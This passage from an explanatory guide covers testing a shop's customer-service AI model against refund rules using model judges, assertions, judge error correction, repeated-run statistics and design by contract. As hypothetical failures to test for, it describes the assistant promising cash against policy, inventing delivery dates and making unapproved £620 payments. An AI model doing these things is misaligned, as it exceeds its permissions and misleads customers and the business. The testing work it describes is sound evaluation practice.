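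Embedding similarity handles rewording better. A model turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and the score measures how close two lists are. But an answer offering cash for a table and one offering credit for the same table are nearly the same in topic, so they will probably get similar scores.

Other ready-made scores need no reference text. A helpfulness score rates how well a reply serves the user, so it can be high for a reply that offers a cash refund on day 31, even though this breaks the organisation's rules. A faithfulness score measures whether the retrieved documents support the reply. This is useful for R4, because the order record wouldn't support an invented delivery date. But if an old help page still lists a 45-day limit for cash refunds, a reply that repeats it is faithful to the page but breaks R2.

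*AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared 48 ready-made metrics with metrics built for a particular task. For each task, a language model wrote new criteria and turned them into 17 model judges. The system chose 30 promising candidates from both groups, fitted a regression to people's ratings of the outputs, and kept a weighted combination of up to five metrics. It needed only about 80 ratings, and more ratings did not improve the results much.

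The comparison used Kendall's τ, which measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. These are the results with Qwen3-32B as the judging model:

| Task | Best ready-made metric | Ordinary model judge | AutoMetrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplifying sentences | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Chatbot helpfulness | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Product descriptions | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.38 |
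| Code completion | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Travel planning | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.37 |

Ready-made metrics did about as well as anything else at rating chatbot helpfulness, which some of them were designed to measure. They did much worse on product descriptions and travel plans, for which no metric had been designed. The table overstates their performance, because the researchers used people's ratings to pick the best of the 48 metrics for each task. An earlier method that combined several ready-made metrics scored −0.21 on product descriptions, so it tended to give higher scores to the descriptions people liked less.

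Building metrics for the task does not always help. When Ryan and colleagues used only one kind of metric at a time, those built for the task did better on three tasks and ready-made ones did better on two. With GPT-4o-mini as the judging model, the full method scored −0.03 on travel planning, where the dataset had only 72 examples. The 33.4% improvement reported in the abstract does not match the paper's results table.

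Even at the best score in the table, 0.38, the metric's ranking matches people's for only about 69% of pairs of outputs, compared with 50% by chance. The ratings also concern how good an output is, not whether it keeps a rule. The shop could use such a metric to notice that its assistant's replies are getting clumsier, but not to decide whether a particular reply kept R2.

### Code assertions

An assertion is a line of code that checks whether a condition is true and fails the test if it is not. Song uses assertions to check that an output has the right structure, its cited sources exist, the agent stayed within its permissions and the numbers add up. At the furniture shop, code can read the payment ledger after each run and confirm that the customer received exactly £320 of credit and no cash. This check always gives the same result for the same ledger and costs almost nothing to run.

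Code can also check the order of events. *interwhen* (2026), a framework for checking models while they work, counts a run as compliant only if it breaks no rule at any point. This matters for R3. If the assistant pays out £620 and a person approves it a minute later, the final records look the same as if the approval had come first, but the tool calls show that the payment broke the rule.

Assertions give wrong results when they don't match the rule. If an assertion requires a particular sequence of tool calls, it will fail an assistant that looks up the order twice and then does everything right. An assistant that issues a £320 credit and also pays £320 in cash will pass if the assertion checks only for the credit. The shop can find many such mistakes by writing a few good and bad runs by hand and checking that the code sorts them correctly.

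Free text is harder to check. For R4, a program can find "14 March" in a reply and look for it in the order record, but it might miss "a week on Tuesday" or "in time for your party". It can confirm that a cited help page exists and contains the quoted words, but not that those words support the assistant's conclusion. *interwhen* allows for both kinds of rule by using formal checks, a model or both.

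### Model judges

A model judge receives the reply, some background and a rubric (written marking instructions). It can detect meaning that code misses. For example, "The money will be back on your card by Friday" promises a cash refund without using the word "cash", and a judge with a rubric for R2 should flag it.

Judges agree with experts more often on some questions than on others. Choi and colleagues had an expert mark the replies in one of their eight scenarios, a city government, using the same instructions as the judge. The expert and the judge agreed on whether the assistant had refused in 95.7% of replies, and on the overall verdict, which depends heavily on refusals, in 95.4%. They agreed on whether the reply followed the rules in only 89.7% of cases.

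That last figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because the expert and the judge disagreed on about one reply in ten, and the judge found that only about 11% of replies to plain prohibited requests broke a rule. The disagreement is nearly as large as the rate being measured. The audit also could not reveal a mistake in the marking instructions, since the expert and the judge both followed them.

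Liu and colleagues checked judges on the harder task of marking replies to requests that fall under several rules. People marked 200 replies and found errors in 115. The judges then marked the same replies, using each request's list of required and forbidden content. All the judges also marked the same larger set of replies.

| Judge | Agreement with people | Errors missed | Correct replies failed | Error rate reported on the larger set |
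|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.5% | 30.4% | 4.7% | 32.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.0% | 27.8% | 2.4% | 33.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.0% | 13.9% | 11.8% | 46.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 81.0% | 16.5% | 22.4% | 55.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 0.0% | 44.7% | 69.7% |

Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.5 agreed with people almost equally often but made opposite mistakes. GPT-5.5 caught every error but failed nearly half of the correct replies, while Gemini 3 Flash rarely failed a correct reply but missed almost a third of the errors. An agreement rate alone doesn't show this difference, so a team needs to measure both its judge's sensitivity (the share of real violations it flags) and its specificity (the share of compliant replies it passes).

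#### One rule or the whole rule set

The judge's instructions mattered more than the choice of model. When Gemini 3 Flash received the company's whole rule set instead of the list for each request, its agreement with people fell from 80.5% to 56.5%, and it caught only 26% of the errors. A judge that called every reply wrong would have agreed with people 57.5% of the time. With the whole rule set, the judge first has to work out which rules apply and how they combine, the same task the assistant found difficult. The shop can avoid this by writing down the acceptable outcome for each test case in advance.

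Another option is to ask about one rule at a time. Zhang and colleagues tried this with GPT-5.5 in *SafePyramid*, the benchmark of finished conversations described earlier. When the rules were independent, the share of conversations for which the model listed exactly the right violations fell from 54% to 48%. When the rules had exceptions and conditions, the share rose from 35% to 52%. In the one-at-a-time version, each rule came with the relevant context already organised, so the model did not have to search for its exceptions.

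A judge given a rule without its connections to other rules can correctly find that a reply follows that rule, even when the reply breaks another. Suppose the assistant immediately issues £620 of store credit on day 45. A judge given only R2 will pass this, but the reply breaks R3 if the shop decides that store credit counts as a refund. Separate checks also produce more false alarms in total, as with the request filters described earlier.

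Judges may do better if they see how an expert would reason. In *Scaling Policy Compliance Assessment in Language Models with Policy Reasoning Traces*, Imperial and Tayyar Madabushi (2025) had models generate traces, which are step-by-step explanations that connect a case to the clauses of a policy. Using these traces in the prompt or in training made both open and commercial models significantly better at assessing compliance, and better at citing the right clause. Their best-known results concern HIPAA, the American health privacy law, and GDPR, the European data protection law. Models were presumably trained on a great deal of text about both, so the gain might differ for a shop's private rules. Still, traces are easy to try, and an expert can check the clauses a judge cites.

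### Shared blind spots

Most language models learn from similar text, and a judge model may even come from the same company as the assistant it marks, so the two may misread a rule in the same way. Suppose the assistant breaks a rule in 4% of its replies. If the judge misses a tenth of these violations at random, 0.4% of replies break the rule unnoticed. But if the assistant breaks the rule because it misreads it, and the judge misreads it in the same way, the judge could miss every violation and report a perfect score.

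The available evidence does not settle how common this is. Choi and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to judge models including GPT-5, which got the lowest marks for prohibited requests, so the judge did not obviously favour its relative. Liu and colleagues replaced Gemini 3 Flash with Claude Opus 4.7 as the judge, and no model moved by more than one place in the ranking, although the nine models included a relative of each judge. Neither result rules out a mistake that all the models share.

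*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compares two judges that marked Gemma 3 12B's and Qwen 2.5 7B's answers to biology questions. It measures the judges by Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1), which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one no better than chance. Gemma 4 31B had a J of only 0.18 on the answers from Gemma 3, its older relative, but 0.53 on Qwen's. Mistral Large, an unrelated judge, had a similar gap, with 0.09 and 0.38, so Gemma 4's low score on Gemma 3's answers may not be due to their shared family. Some models' mistakes seem to be hard for any judge to spot.

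Choosing a judge from a different company is therefore sensible, but it doesn't solve the problem. The shop should measure the judge's sensitivity on real mistakes that people have found in its own assistant's answers. Violations that a developer invents, such as "Here is your £320 in cash!", are probably easier to catch, so testing on them would overstate the judge's sensitivity.

### Expert review

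Experts can notice problems that nobody thought to put in a rubric. The returns manager may see that the assistant followed R2 but told the customer to take the table to a warehouse that closed in May. Experts also supply the labels that a team uses to check its judges, so if they mark an answer wrongly, the mistake can affect every later result.

Human graders make mistakes and, as described earlier, may change their criteria while they grade. Liu and colleagues say that replies involving several rules are difficult even for strong annotators. Choi and colleagues used a single expert to audit the judge, so nobody knows how often a second expert would have disagreed. As with the test cases, two people should separately mark a sample of replies before the shop relies on either person's labels. If they agree on only 90% of the replies, a judge that agrees with one of them 90% of the time may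 be as good as anyone can show.

Expert marking also takes a lot of time. At two minutes per reply, marking 1,000 replies takes more than 33 hours, and the shop would have to repeat the work for each new version of its assistant. The shop can save time by having experts mark only a sample and using their marks to find out how far it can trust the judge on the rest.

### Correcting a judge's count

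Suppose experts have labelled 100 replies that break R2 and 200 that keep it. The judge flags 90 of the 100 and passes 190 of the 200, so its sensitivity is 0.90 and its specificity is 0.95. It then marks 1,000 new replies and flags 8% of them. Some of those flags are false alarms, and the judge has also missed some violations:

flagged rate = true violation rate × sensitivity + (1 − true violation rate) × (1 − specificity)

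Solving for the true violation rate gives

true violation rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here that is (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.85, or about 3.5%. Of the 80 flagged replies, about 32 break the rule and 48 are false alarms. Most flags are wrong even though the judge correctly passes 95% of compliant replies, because compliant replies far outnumber violations.

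Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. In their simulations, the usual 95% margin of error around a judge's raw score almost never contained the true value. With the correction, the margin contained the true value about 95% of the time.

The correction also removes much of the disagreement among the five judges in the table. Adjusting each reported error rate for that judge's sensitivity and specificity gives 43% for Gemini 3 Flash, 44% for Claude Opus 4.7, 45% for GPT-5.5, 46% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 54% for DeepSeek-V3.2. So most of the disagreement came from how strict the judges were, and a team that knows its judge's sensitivity and specificity can largely correct for it.

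#### The margin of error

The estimate of 3.5% is uncertain because the shop has marked only 1,000 replies, and also because it knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity only from a sample. Lee and colleagues combine these sources of error. With f for the flagged rate, v for the corrected violation rate, Se for sensitivity and Sp for specificity, the 95% margin is approximately

1.96 × √[ f(1 − f)/n + (1 − v)² Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + v² Se(1 − Se)/m₁ ] / (Se + Sp − 1)

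where n is the number of new replies, m₀ the number of labelled compliant replies and m₁ the number of labelled violations. Their full method also adjusts each count slightly to work better with small samples. In the example, the margin is about 4 percentage points, so the true rate could be anywhere from 0% to about 7.5%.

About three-quarters of the variance comes from uncertainty about specificity. The shop can reduce this by labelling more compliant replies, and the rule that Lee and colleagues derive suggests about eight for every violation. Judging more new replies would help much less. The formula's denominator is Youden's J, so a weaker judge widens the margin. At a J of 0.2, the same uncertainty in the counts would make it more than four times as wide. If the flagged rate is below 5%, the formula gives a negative number, which people report as zero.

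#### When the judge's error rates change

The correction assumes that the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on the new replies as on the labelled ones. The violation rate can differ between the two sets, so the shop can collect extra violations for labelling. But a change in how the assistant writes can make the correction wrong. Suppose a new version breaks R2 as often as before but more often repeats the customer's word "cash" when it declines. The judge wrongly flags more of these refusals, and its specificity falls from 0.95 to 0.93. It now flags 9.9% of replies, and correcting with the old figures gives a violation rate of 5.8%. The shop would think that violations had risen by more than half, although the true rate was the same.

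Fiedler found this problem among the biology questions, where applying one set of error rates to both models led to a confident conclusion that one was less accurate when it was in fact more accurate. Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model and reporting the difference, with margins of error, before using shared figures. Ryan and colleagues found that metrics built with one model worked less well when another model ran them, so the shop should also recalibrate whenever it replaces the judge.

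#### Using the labels directly

A shop with 300 expert labels might do better to skip the corrected judge and have experts mark 300 randomly chosen new replies. At a violation rate of 3.5%, the margin of error would be about 2 points, half that of the corrected judge. Lee and colleagues show that judges have the greatest advantage when about half of all outputs pass, whereas a shop hopes that violations are rare. To meet their condition for beating the experts, the shop's judge would need a specificity of almost 98%, even if it could mark unlimited replies. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two replies, was good enough to beat direct human marking, though GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier benchmark.

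An even better method is to use the judge to choose which replies the experts read. They could mark all 80 flagged replies and 220 chosen at random from the other 920. They would find about 32 violations among the flagged replies and perhaps one among the rest, which would reduce the margin to roughly 1.3 points. This figure is crude because the judge misses so few violations that a sample of 220 might contain none. But the method does not assume that the judge's error rates stay the same, and it gives the developer a list of real violations to fix.

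### Grading R2

For the £320 table on day 31, the shop can combine code and a judge. After the run, code checks that the ledger shows £320 of store credit on that order and no payment to a card or bank account. The judge reads the conversation and decides whether the assistant promised cash. The run passes only if both checks pass, as in Song's method.

Neither check is enough alone. An assistant might issue the credit correctly but tell the customer that £320 will be back on their card by Friday. The ledger would be right, but the shop would have made a promise it did not intend to keep, much as happened with Air Canada's chatbot. Another assistant might explain R2 correctly but call the wrong payment tool, which a judge that reads only the messages would miss.

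The judge's rubric should define what counts as a promise. It could say that a reply fails if it states or implies that the customer will receive money for this order by card, bank transfer or cash, and that a reply does not fail for repeating the customer's request or turning it down. This distinction needs testing, because Zhang and colleagues found that even GPT-5.5 sometimes treats a statement that a chatbot quotes or denies as one that it makes. The labelled examples should therefore include sentences such as these:

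- "I understand you'd like cash, but I can only offer store credit." (pass)
- "You would have had a cash refund if you had written yesterday." (pass)
- "It's going back to the card you paid with." (fail)
- "Take the credit for now and we'll swap it for cash next week." (fail)

The judge sometimes cannot reach a verdict, for instance because a message is cut off. Song counts this as a failure for rules about safety or abstention, such as R5. For rules about quality, Song leaves the run out of the pass rate and reports the number of such runs separately. An unintended promise of cash can cost the shop money, so it would be safer to count an undecided R2 check as a failure until someone has read the conversation.

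## How many runs are needed when the same input gives different outputs?

The assistant may give store credit for the £320 table in one run and promise cash in the next, after the same message, so a single pass is weak evidence that it keeps R2. The number of runs the shop needs depends mostly on how rare a failure it wants to rule out. It needs 59 runs without a failure to rule out a failure rate above about 5%, and about 300 to rule out a rate above 1%.

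### Why outputs vary

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software running it usually samples one, meaning it picks at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the choice favours likely tokens. At temperature zero the software always picks the most likely token, so identical requests should get identical replies.

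Language models often give different answers to the same input, even at temperature zero. In a test for *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, the AI lab Thinking Machines sent the model Qwen3-235B the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting. The model gave 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

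The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order of an addition can change its result. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is rounded away. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A server handles several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds numbers. The reply to one customer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server at the time. The differences are tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, they can change which one ranks higher, and the rest of the reply may then differ.

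Thinking Machines attributes the variation at temperature zero mainly to batching. Engineers often blame parallel processors that finish in an unpredictable order, but repeating the same calculation at the same batch size gives identical results, so this is not the main cause. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) also attributes the variation in SGLang, a program for running models, to batching, along with caching.

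This variation is avoidable. When Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected their order, all 1,000 answers came out the same. The change also slowed processing, from 26 seconds to 42 for 1,000 requests in a separate test with a smaller model. An organisation that rents its model from a provider usually cannot make this change itself.

Exact repeatability would help a developer reproduce a failure, but one run would still not be enough. A repeatable assistant could handle "I'd like my money back for the table" correctly every time and get "can i get a refund on this table" wrong every time. Repeating the first message would never reveal the failure on the second, so the developer would have to vary the wording. In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) call for agents that are consistent across users with the same request and robust to small changes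 in the conversation. The benchmark's simulated customer can phrase the request differently each time, so repeating a task tests both.

### pass@k and pass^k

Two measures summarise repeated runs. pass@k is the chance that at least one of k independent runs succeeds, averaged over the test cases. It suits code generation, where a programmer can run several attempts through unit tests and keep one that works. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the chance that all k runs succeed, for work such as customer service that has to go right every time.

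For a single case that succeeds with probability p in each run, the formulas are

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

An assistant that is right half the time scores 97% on pass@5 (at least one of five runs succeeds) and 3% on pass^5 (all five succeed). An assistant that succeeds in 98% of runs gets five in a row right only about 90% of the time (0.98⁵ = 0.904).

Nobody knows p exactly, so testers estimate both measures from n runs of each case, of which c succeed. Writing C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a, the unbiased estimates are

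pass^k = average over cases of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − average over cases of C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

If a case succeeds in eight of ten runs, its pass^3 is 56/120, or 47%. Its pass@3 is 100%, because any three of those runs include at least one success. Cubing 0.8 would give 51%, and this method overestimates pass^3 on average. If the shop runs each case exactly k times, pass^k is the share of cases on which every run succeeds.

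The averaging has to happen case by case. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, succeeded in about 61% of runs on τ-bench's retail tasks, and its pass^8 was about 25%. If the chance of success had been 61% on every task, pass^8 would have been only 2%. The agent must have completed some tasks almost every time and others rarely. An overall success rate isn't enough to work out pass^k, so the shop should look at the results for each case.

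Some guides use the names differently. *Behavioral testing for AI agents* (2026), from the software company Red Hat, describes a "pass@k" test that runs a query eight times and requires the agent to choose the right tools in, for example, 85% of runs. That means at least seven of the eight runs must succeed, which is neither of the measures above. With so few runs, an agent that is right 90% of the time will fail this test 19% of the time, and one that is right 75% of the time will pass it 37% of the time. Red Hat warns of false failures near the threshold and suggests starting 5–10% below the target. A lower threshold reduces false failures but passes more bad agents, whereas extra runs reduce both errors.

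### What a clean record proves

If an assistant breaks a rule in a fraction q of its runs, the chance of seeing n clean runs in a row is (1 − q)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is large

| Clean runs in a row | Failure rates ruled out | Chance of missing a 2% failure rate |
|---|---|---|
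| 3 | Above 63% | 94% |
| 5 | Above 45% | 90% |
| 59 | Above 5% | 30% |
| 149 | Above 2% | 5% |
| 300 | Above 1% | 0.2% |

For rules about safety and abstention, Song sets an absolute threshold: a pass^k of 100% with three to five runs per case. This is a much weaker guarantee for a single case than it sounds, because a case that breaks a rule in 2% of runs will still pass all five runs about 90% of the time. The requirement works better against faults that affect many cases. If 20 cases each break R3 in 2% of runs, the chance that all 100 runs (five per case) pass is only 13%. A rare fault that occurs in only one situation, such as when the order system fails halfway through a refund, will usually go undetected.

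The shop can also pool results across cases. If 60 cases each pass five times, the average failure rate over those cases is probably below 1%. One case could still fail 45% of the time, because that would add only 0.75 percentage points to the average. The 1% estimate also doesn't cover customers whose requests are unlike any of the 60 cases.

These calculations assume that the runs are independent and that the grader catches every violation. If the test does not restore the order record after each run, the order will already have a refund on the second run, and the assistant will face a different situation. Song's method also clears the agent's memory between cases for this reason. If the grader misses a tenth of violations, 300 clean runs rule out failure rates above about 1.1% instead of 1%.

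### Comparing two versions

Suppose the developer changes the prompt and runs the old and new versions once each on the same 100 cases. The old version passes 80 and the new one 89. The new version fixes 12 cases that used to fail and breaks three that used to pass.

McNemar's test uses only those 15 cases, because the other 85 came out the same under both versions. If the versions were equally good, each changed case would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. With n₀₁ for the cases fixed and n₁₀ for the cases broken, the statistic is

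χ² = (|n₀₁ − n₁₀| − 1)² / (n₀₁ + n₁₀) = (|12 − 3| − 1)² / 15 = 4.27

This is above 3.84, the usual cut-off for significance at the 5% level. When few cases change, it is better to calculate the probability exactly. The chance that 15 coin tosses split 12 to 3 or more unevenly, in either direction, is about 0.035, so the improvement is probably real. Treating 80% and 89% as results from two unrelated sets of cases would give a p-value of about 0.08, so matching the cases makes the test more sensitive.

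In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) used simulations to find which methods work for evaluations with fewer than 100 cases. For a comparison like this one, Arawjo recommends a variant called mid-p, which counts only half the probability of the observed split and gives a p-value of 0.021 here.

The three broken cases still matter even if the overall improvement is significant. Some may have failed by chance, because a case that succeeds in 90% of runs will give different results in two runs of the *same* version 18% of the time. The developer can check by running each of the three another 20 times on both versions. But if one of them involved an unapproved £620 payment, the shop has a problem regardless of the overall statistics.

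The test can also miss real damage when few cases change. If a new version breaks five cases and fixes none, the exact p-value is 0.0625, which is not significant. For this situation, *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) adds a third verdict to pass and fail, "inconclusive", which means there are too few runs to tell a real change from chance. Bhardwaj calculates that detecting a ten-point drop in one scenario takes about 100 runs, if the tester accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing the drop.

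### Small samples and many rules

Familiar formulas for margins of error break down on small test sets. If the assistant passes 19 of 20 cases, the textbook formula puts the true pass rate between 85% and 105%. The Wilson interval, which Arawjo recommends for a single pass rate, avoids such impossible values. For a pass rate p from n cases, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is

[ p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

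For 19 out of 20, this gives an interval of 76% to 99%. Arawjo warns against another popular method, the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the results. In the simulations, its intervals were too narrow nearly everywhere. Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 cases. If the shop has only three cases for R5, it should list the three results and leave out the percentage.

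Bayesian methods are another option for small numbers of runs. They start with a range of plausible success rates and narrow it as results arrive. *Don’t Pass@𝑘* recommends Bayesian estimates instead of pass@k, and found that they produced a stable ranking of models on maths competition problems with fewer runs than pass@k.

Testing several rules separately raises the chance of a false alarm. If the shop compares two versions on each of its five rules at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 23% even if nothing has changed. With 30 rules it is 79%, assuming in both cases that the tests are independent. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each of five rules would need a p-value below 0.01. If all 15 changed cases in the example belonged to R2, their p-value of 0.035 would no longer count as significant.

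The Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary when the comparisons share cases. For comparing several versions with one another, Arawjo recommends Shaffer's procedure or, with at least 30 cases, the Romano–Wolf procedure. Both limit false alarms but miss fewer real differences than Bonferroni does.

Any such correction still makes real differences harder to detect, which makes it a poor choice for rules like R3. One unapproved payment in a test proves that the assistant can break the rule, so no p-value is needed. With the correction, the shop needs about 90 clean runs for each rule, instead of 59, to be 95% confident that *all* five rules have failure rates below 5%.

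### Cases that come from the same scenario

The shop could produce 100 cases quickly by writing ten scenarios and having a model reword each one ten times. But the ten versions of a scenario share whatever makes it easy or difficult, so the assistant will tend to pass or fail them together.

In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) measured this effect on a maths benchmark that generates many variants of each question from a template. A small model's score on 100 questions had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points across random selections when each question came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the questions came from ten templates with ten variants each. Ordinary 95% intervals did not widen to reflect the larger spread, and contained the true score only about half the time.

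Statisticians describe the loss with the design effect,

1 + (V − 1)ρ

where V is the number of cases from each source and ρ is how strongly results from the same source resemble one another, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). For the maths templates ρ was about 0.74, so with ten variants each the design effect was 7.7. The 100 questions were worth only about 13 independent ones, and an honest margin of error would be 2.8 times as wide as the ordinary one. Going from five variants per template to ten reduced the uncertainty by only about 2%.

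The effect can be much smaller. On a coding benchmark with tasks from 12 software projects, ρ was typically about 0.04, and 40 tasks from two projects gave about as much evidence as 26 chosen at random. The shop's ρ probably depends on how much its rewordings differ. The shop can estimate it from results for earlier versions of its assistant, much as Qiu predicted the spread for a typical coding system from the public results of only three others. Until it has such results, the number of scenarios is a safer guide than the number of rewordings to how much evidence it has.

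### More cases or more repeats?

The same formula applies to repeated runs, with each case as the source and its runs as the variants. Suppose the shop can afford 300 runs, the assistant succeeds in 90% of them, and ρ is 0.5. The margin of error for its success rate on requests of this kind is then:

| How the shop divides 300 runs | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| 300 cases, 1 run each | ±3.4 points |
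| 60 cases, 5 runs each | ±5.9 points |
| 10 cases, 30 runs each | ±13.4 points |

More cases are better for estimating what Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) call generalized accuracy, meaning performance on all the questions that could have been in the test. Their NIST publication, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, distinguishes this from benchmark accuracy, which is performance on only the questions in the test. If the shop only wants to know how well the assistant handles its 60 existing cases, the choice of cases adds no uncertainty, so the way to get a more precise answer is to repeat the runs.

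How much repeats help also depends on where the variation comes from. NIST's announcement, *New Report*, compares two sets of questions on which models averaged about 83%. On word problems about tables, the models answered each question fairly consistently but did much better on some questions than others. On logic problems, their results varied more when they repeated the same question. Repeats would therefore improve an estimate more for the logic problems, while new questions would improve it more for the table problems.

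Yao and colleagues kept their benchmark small, with 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. While building it, they ran each retail task more than 40 times and checked every one with a low success rate for ambiguous instructions. Repeated runs can thus expose bad test cases as well as bad agents. If the assistant offers cash on day 31 in nearly every run, the developer should check the test data before blaming the model.

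The cost of repeated runs may matter less than it seems. Bhardwaj warns that testing 50 scenarios 100 times each could cost $25,000 to $75,000, assuming each run costs $5 to $15. But the 7,605 runs in *AgentAssay*'s own experiments cost $227, or about three cents each. A short refund conversation probably costs closer to three cents, so 300 runs for R3 might cost about $9. Paying an expert to write and check new cases is likely to cost more.

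A reasonable plan for the shop is to write as many different cases as its experts have time for, run each a few times, and use the remaining runs on cases where a failure would be most expensive, such as refunds above £500 and orders that the assistant cannot read. NAAIMES similarly recommends average scores for typical performance and worst-case figures for risk. The extra runs should not count as ordinary cases in the overall average, because they would give a few difficult situations far too much weight.

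Reusing recorded runs can avoid the need for some new ones. If the developer adds a check for invented delivery dates, they can apply it to last week's conversations without running the assistant again. A new version of the assistant still needs new runs.

### Stopping early

The shop does not always have to finish the runs it planned. If it wants 300 clean runs for R3 and the assistant makes an unapproved payment in the sixth, the shop can stop and fix the problem. A version that breaks R3 in 10% of runs will take ten runs, on average, to break it for the first time.

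For rules that allow occasional failures, a sequential test decides after each run whether to continue. Bhardwaj uses Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which compares how well two success rates explain the results so far. Suppose a 90% success rate is acceptable for politeness and 80% is not. The test starts with a ratio of 1 and multiplies it by 0.8/0.9 after each success and by 0.2/0.1 after each failure. With a 5% chance of rejecting a good version and a 10% chance of accepting a bad one, it rejects the version if the ratio reaches 18 and accepts it if the ratio falls to 0.105. It can therefore accept a version after 20 straight successes or reject one after five straight failures. If the true rate is 90% or 80%, the test takes about 54 runs on average, compared with about 101 for a fixed-length test.

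That matches Bhardwaj's general figure for the method, a saving of about half. In *AgentAssay*'s experiments the saving was 78%. It would explain the higher figure if the agents almost always passed, because a long series of successes ends the test early.

Testing can also stop once the estimate is precise enough, as in the Bayesian method in *Knowing When to Stop* (2026). This method assumes that the cases come in random order and that the model does not change during the test. If the shop ran all its R1 cases first, the test might stop before it reached R5. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) lists two further drawbacks of sequential tests. The stopping point can vary between attempts, which makes results harder to reproduce, and someone has to decide in advance how large a difference matters.

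Stopping as soon as the results look good makes a faulty case more likely to pass. A case that breaks a rule in 30% of runs has a 17% chance of passing five times in a row. If the developer reruns a failed set of five up to twice and keeps the first clean result, the chance of getting a clean set rises to 42%. The shop should therefore choose its stopping rule before the first run and keep the results of every attempt.

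## What do contracts add to tests?

After 300 clean runs, the furniture shop can be fairly confident that its assistant breaks R3 in fewer than 1% of large refunds. But an unapproved payment is still possible, and the runs cover only situations that somebody thought to test. A contract's conditions apply to every call, and a program can check them while customers are using the system. If the check on payments is correct, it blocks an unapproved payment even if the assistant attempts one only once in 10,000 conversations.

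### Obligations on both sides

In 1969 the computer scientist Tony Hoare proposed reasoning about programs with statements of the form {P} C {Q}, which mean that if condition P is true before the command C runs, condition Q will be true when C finishes. Bertrand Meyer developed this idea into a method called design by contract and built it into the programming language Eiffel.

In *Applying "Design by Contract"*, Meyer (1992) explains the method using the example of a courier service in Paris. The customer must hand over a package of no more than 5 kg, with no side longer than two metres, and pay 100 francs. The courier must deliver it within four hours. The customer's obligation is the precondition, and the courier's is the postcondition. The courier can refuse a package that is too heavy or too large, but cannot add conditions for a customer who has met these.

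A contract also shows which side is at fault when it is breached. The caller is at fault if the precondition is false, and the component is at fault if the precondition is true but the postcondition is false. Suppose a £620 refund requires an approval on file, and afterwards the ledger must show £620 against the right order. If the assistant requests the payment without an approval, it is at fault. If the approval was on file but the ledger shows £62, the developer should look at the payment tool.

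An invariant is a condition that every operation must preserve. For the shop, one invariant is that the total repaid on an order never exceeds what the customer paid. It applies to every tool that changes an order, including tools added later.

Meyer also gives a rule for replacing one component with another. The replacement must require no more of its caller than the original did, and it must guarantee at least as much. If the shop changes its payment provider, the new tool must accept every request that the old one accepted, or some customers who are entitled to a refund will stop getting one.

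### What breaks when the component is a model

In Meyer's method, a broken contract always means the software has a bug. Run-time contract checks are mainly for finding bugs, and programmers can turn them off once they trust the code. Meyer also argues against checking the same condition in both the caller and the routine it calls, because redundant checks make a program more complicated and therefore less reliable.

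This advice relies on correct code staying correct. Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, note that the postcondition of a call to a language model "never holds by construction". It holds only where the surrounding program checks it. The developer can improve the prompt or choose a better model, but neither guarantees that the next reply will be acceptable.

A bad reply from a model is therefore an ordinary event, and the program needs a planned response to it. Meyer recommends handling expected problems with normal branching code, not with contract checks that a programmer might switch off. Checks on a model's output should also be normal branching code, and they have to stay on after release.

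The model is often the caller as well. When the assistant calls the payment tool to issue a refund, it is responsible for meeting the precondition, but it is the party least able to guarantee it. The tool therefore has to check the precondition too, even though Meyer would consider that check redundant between two pieces of conventional code.

### Checking a reply and trying again

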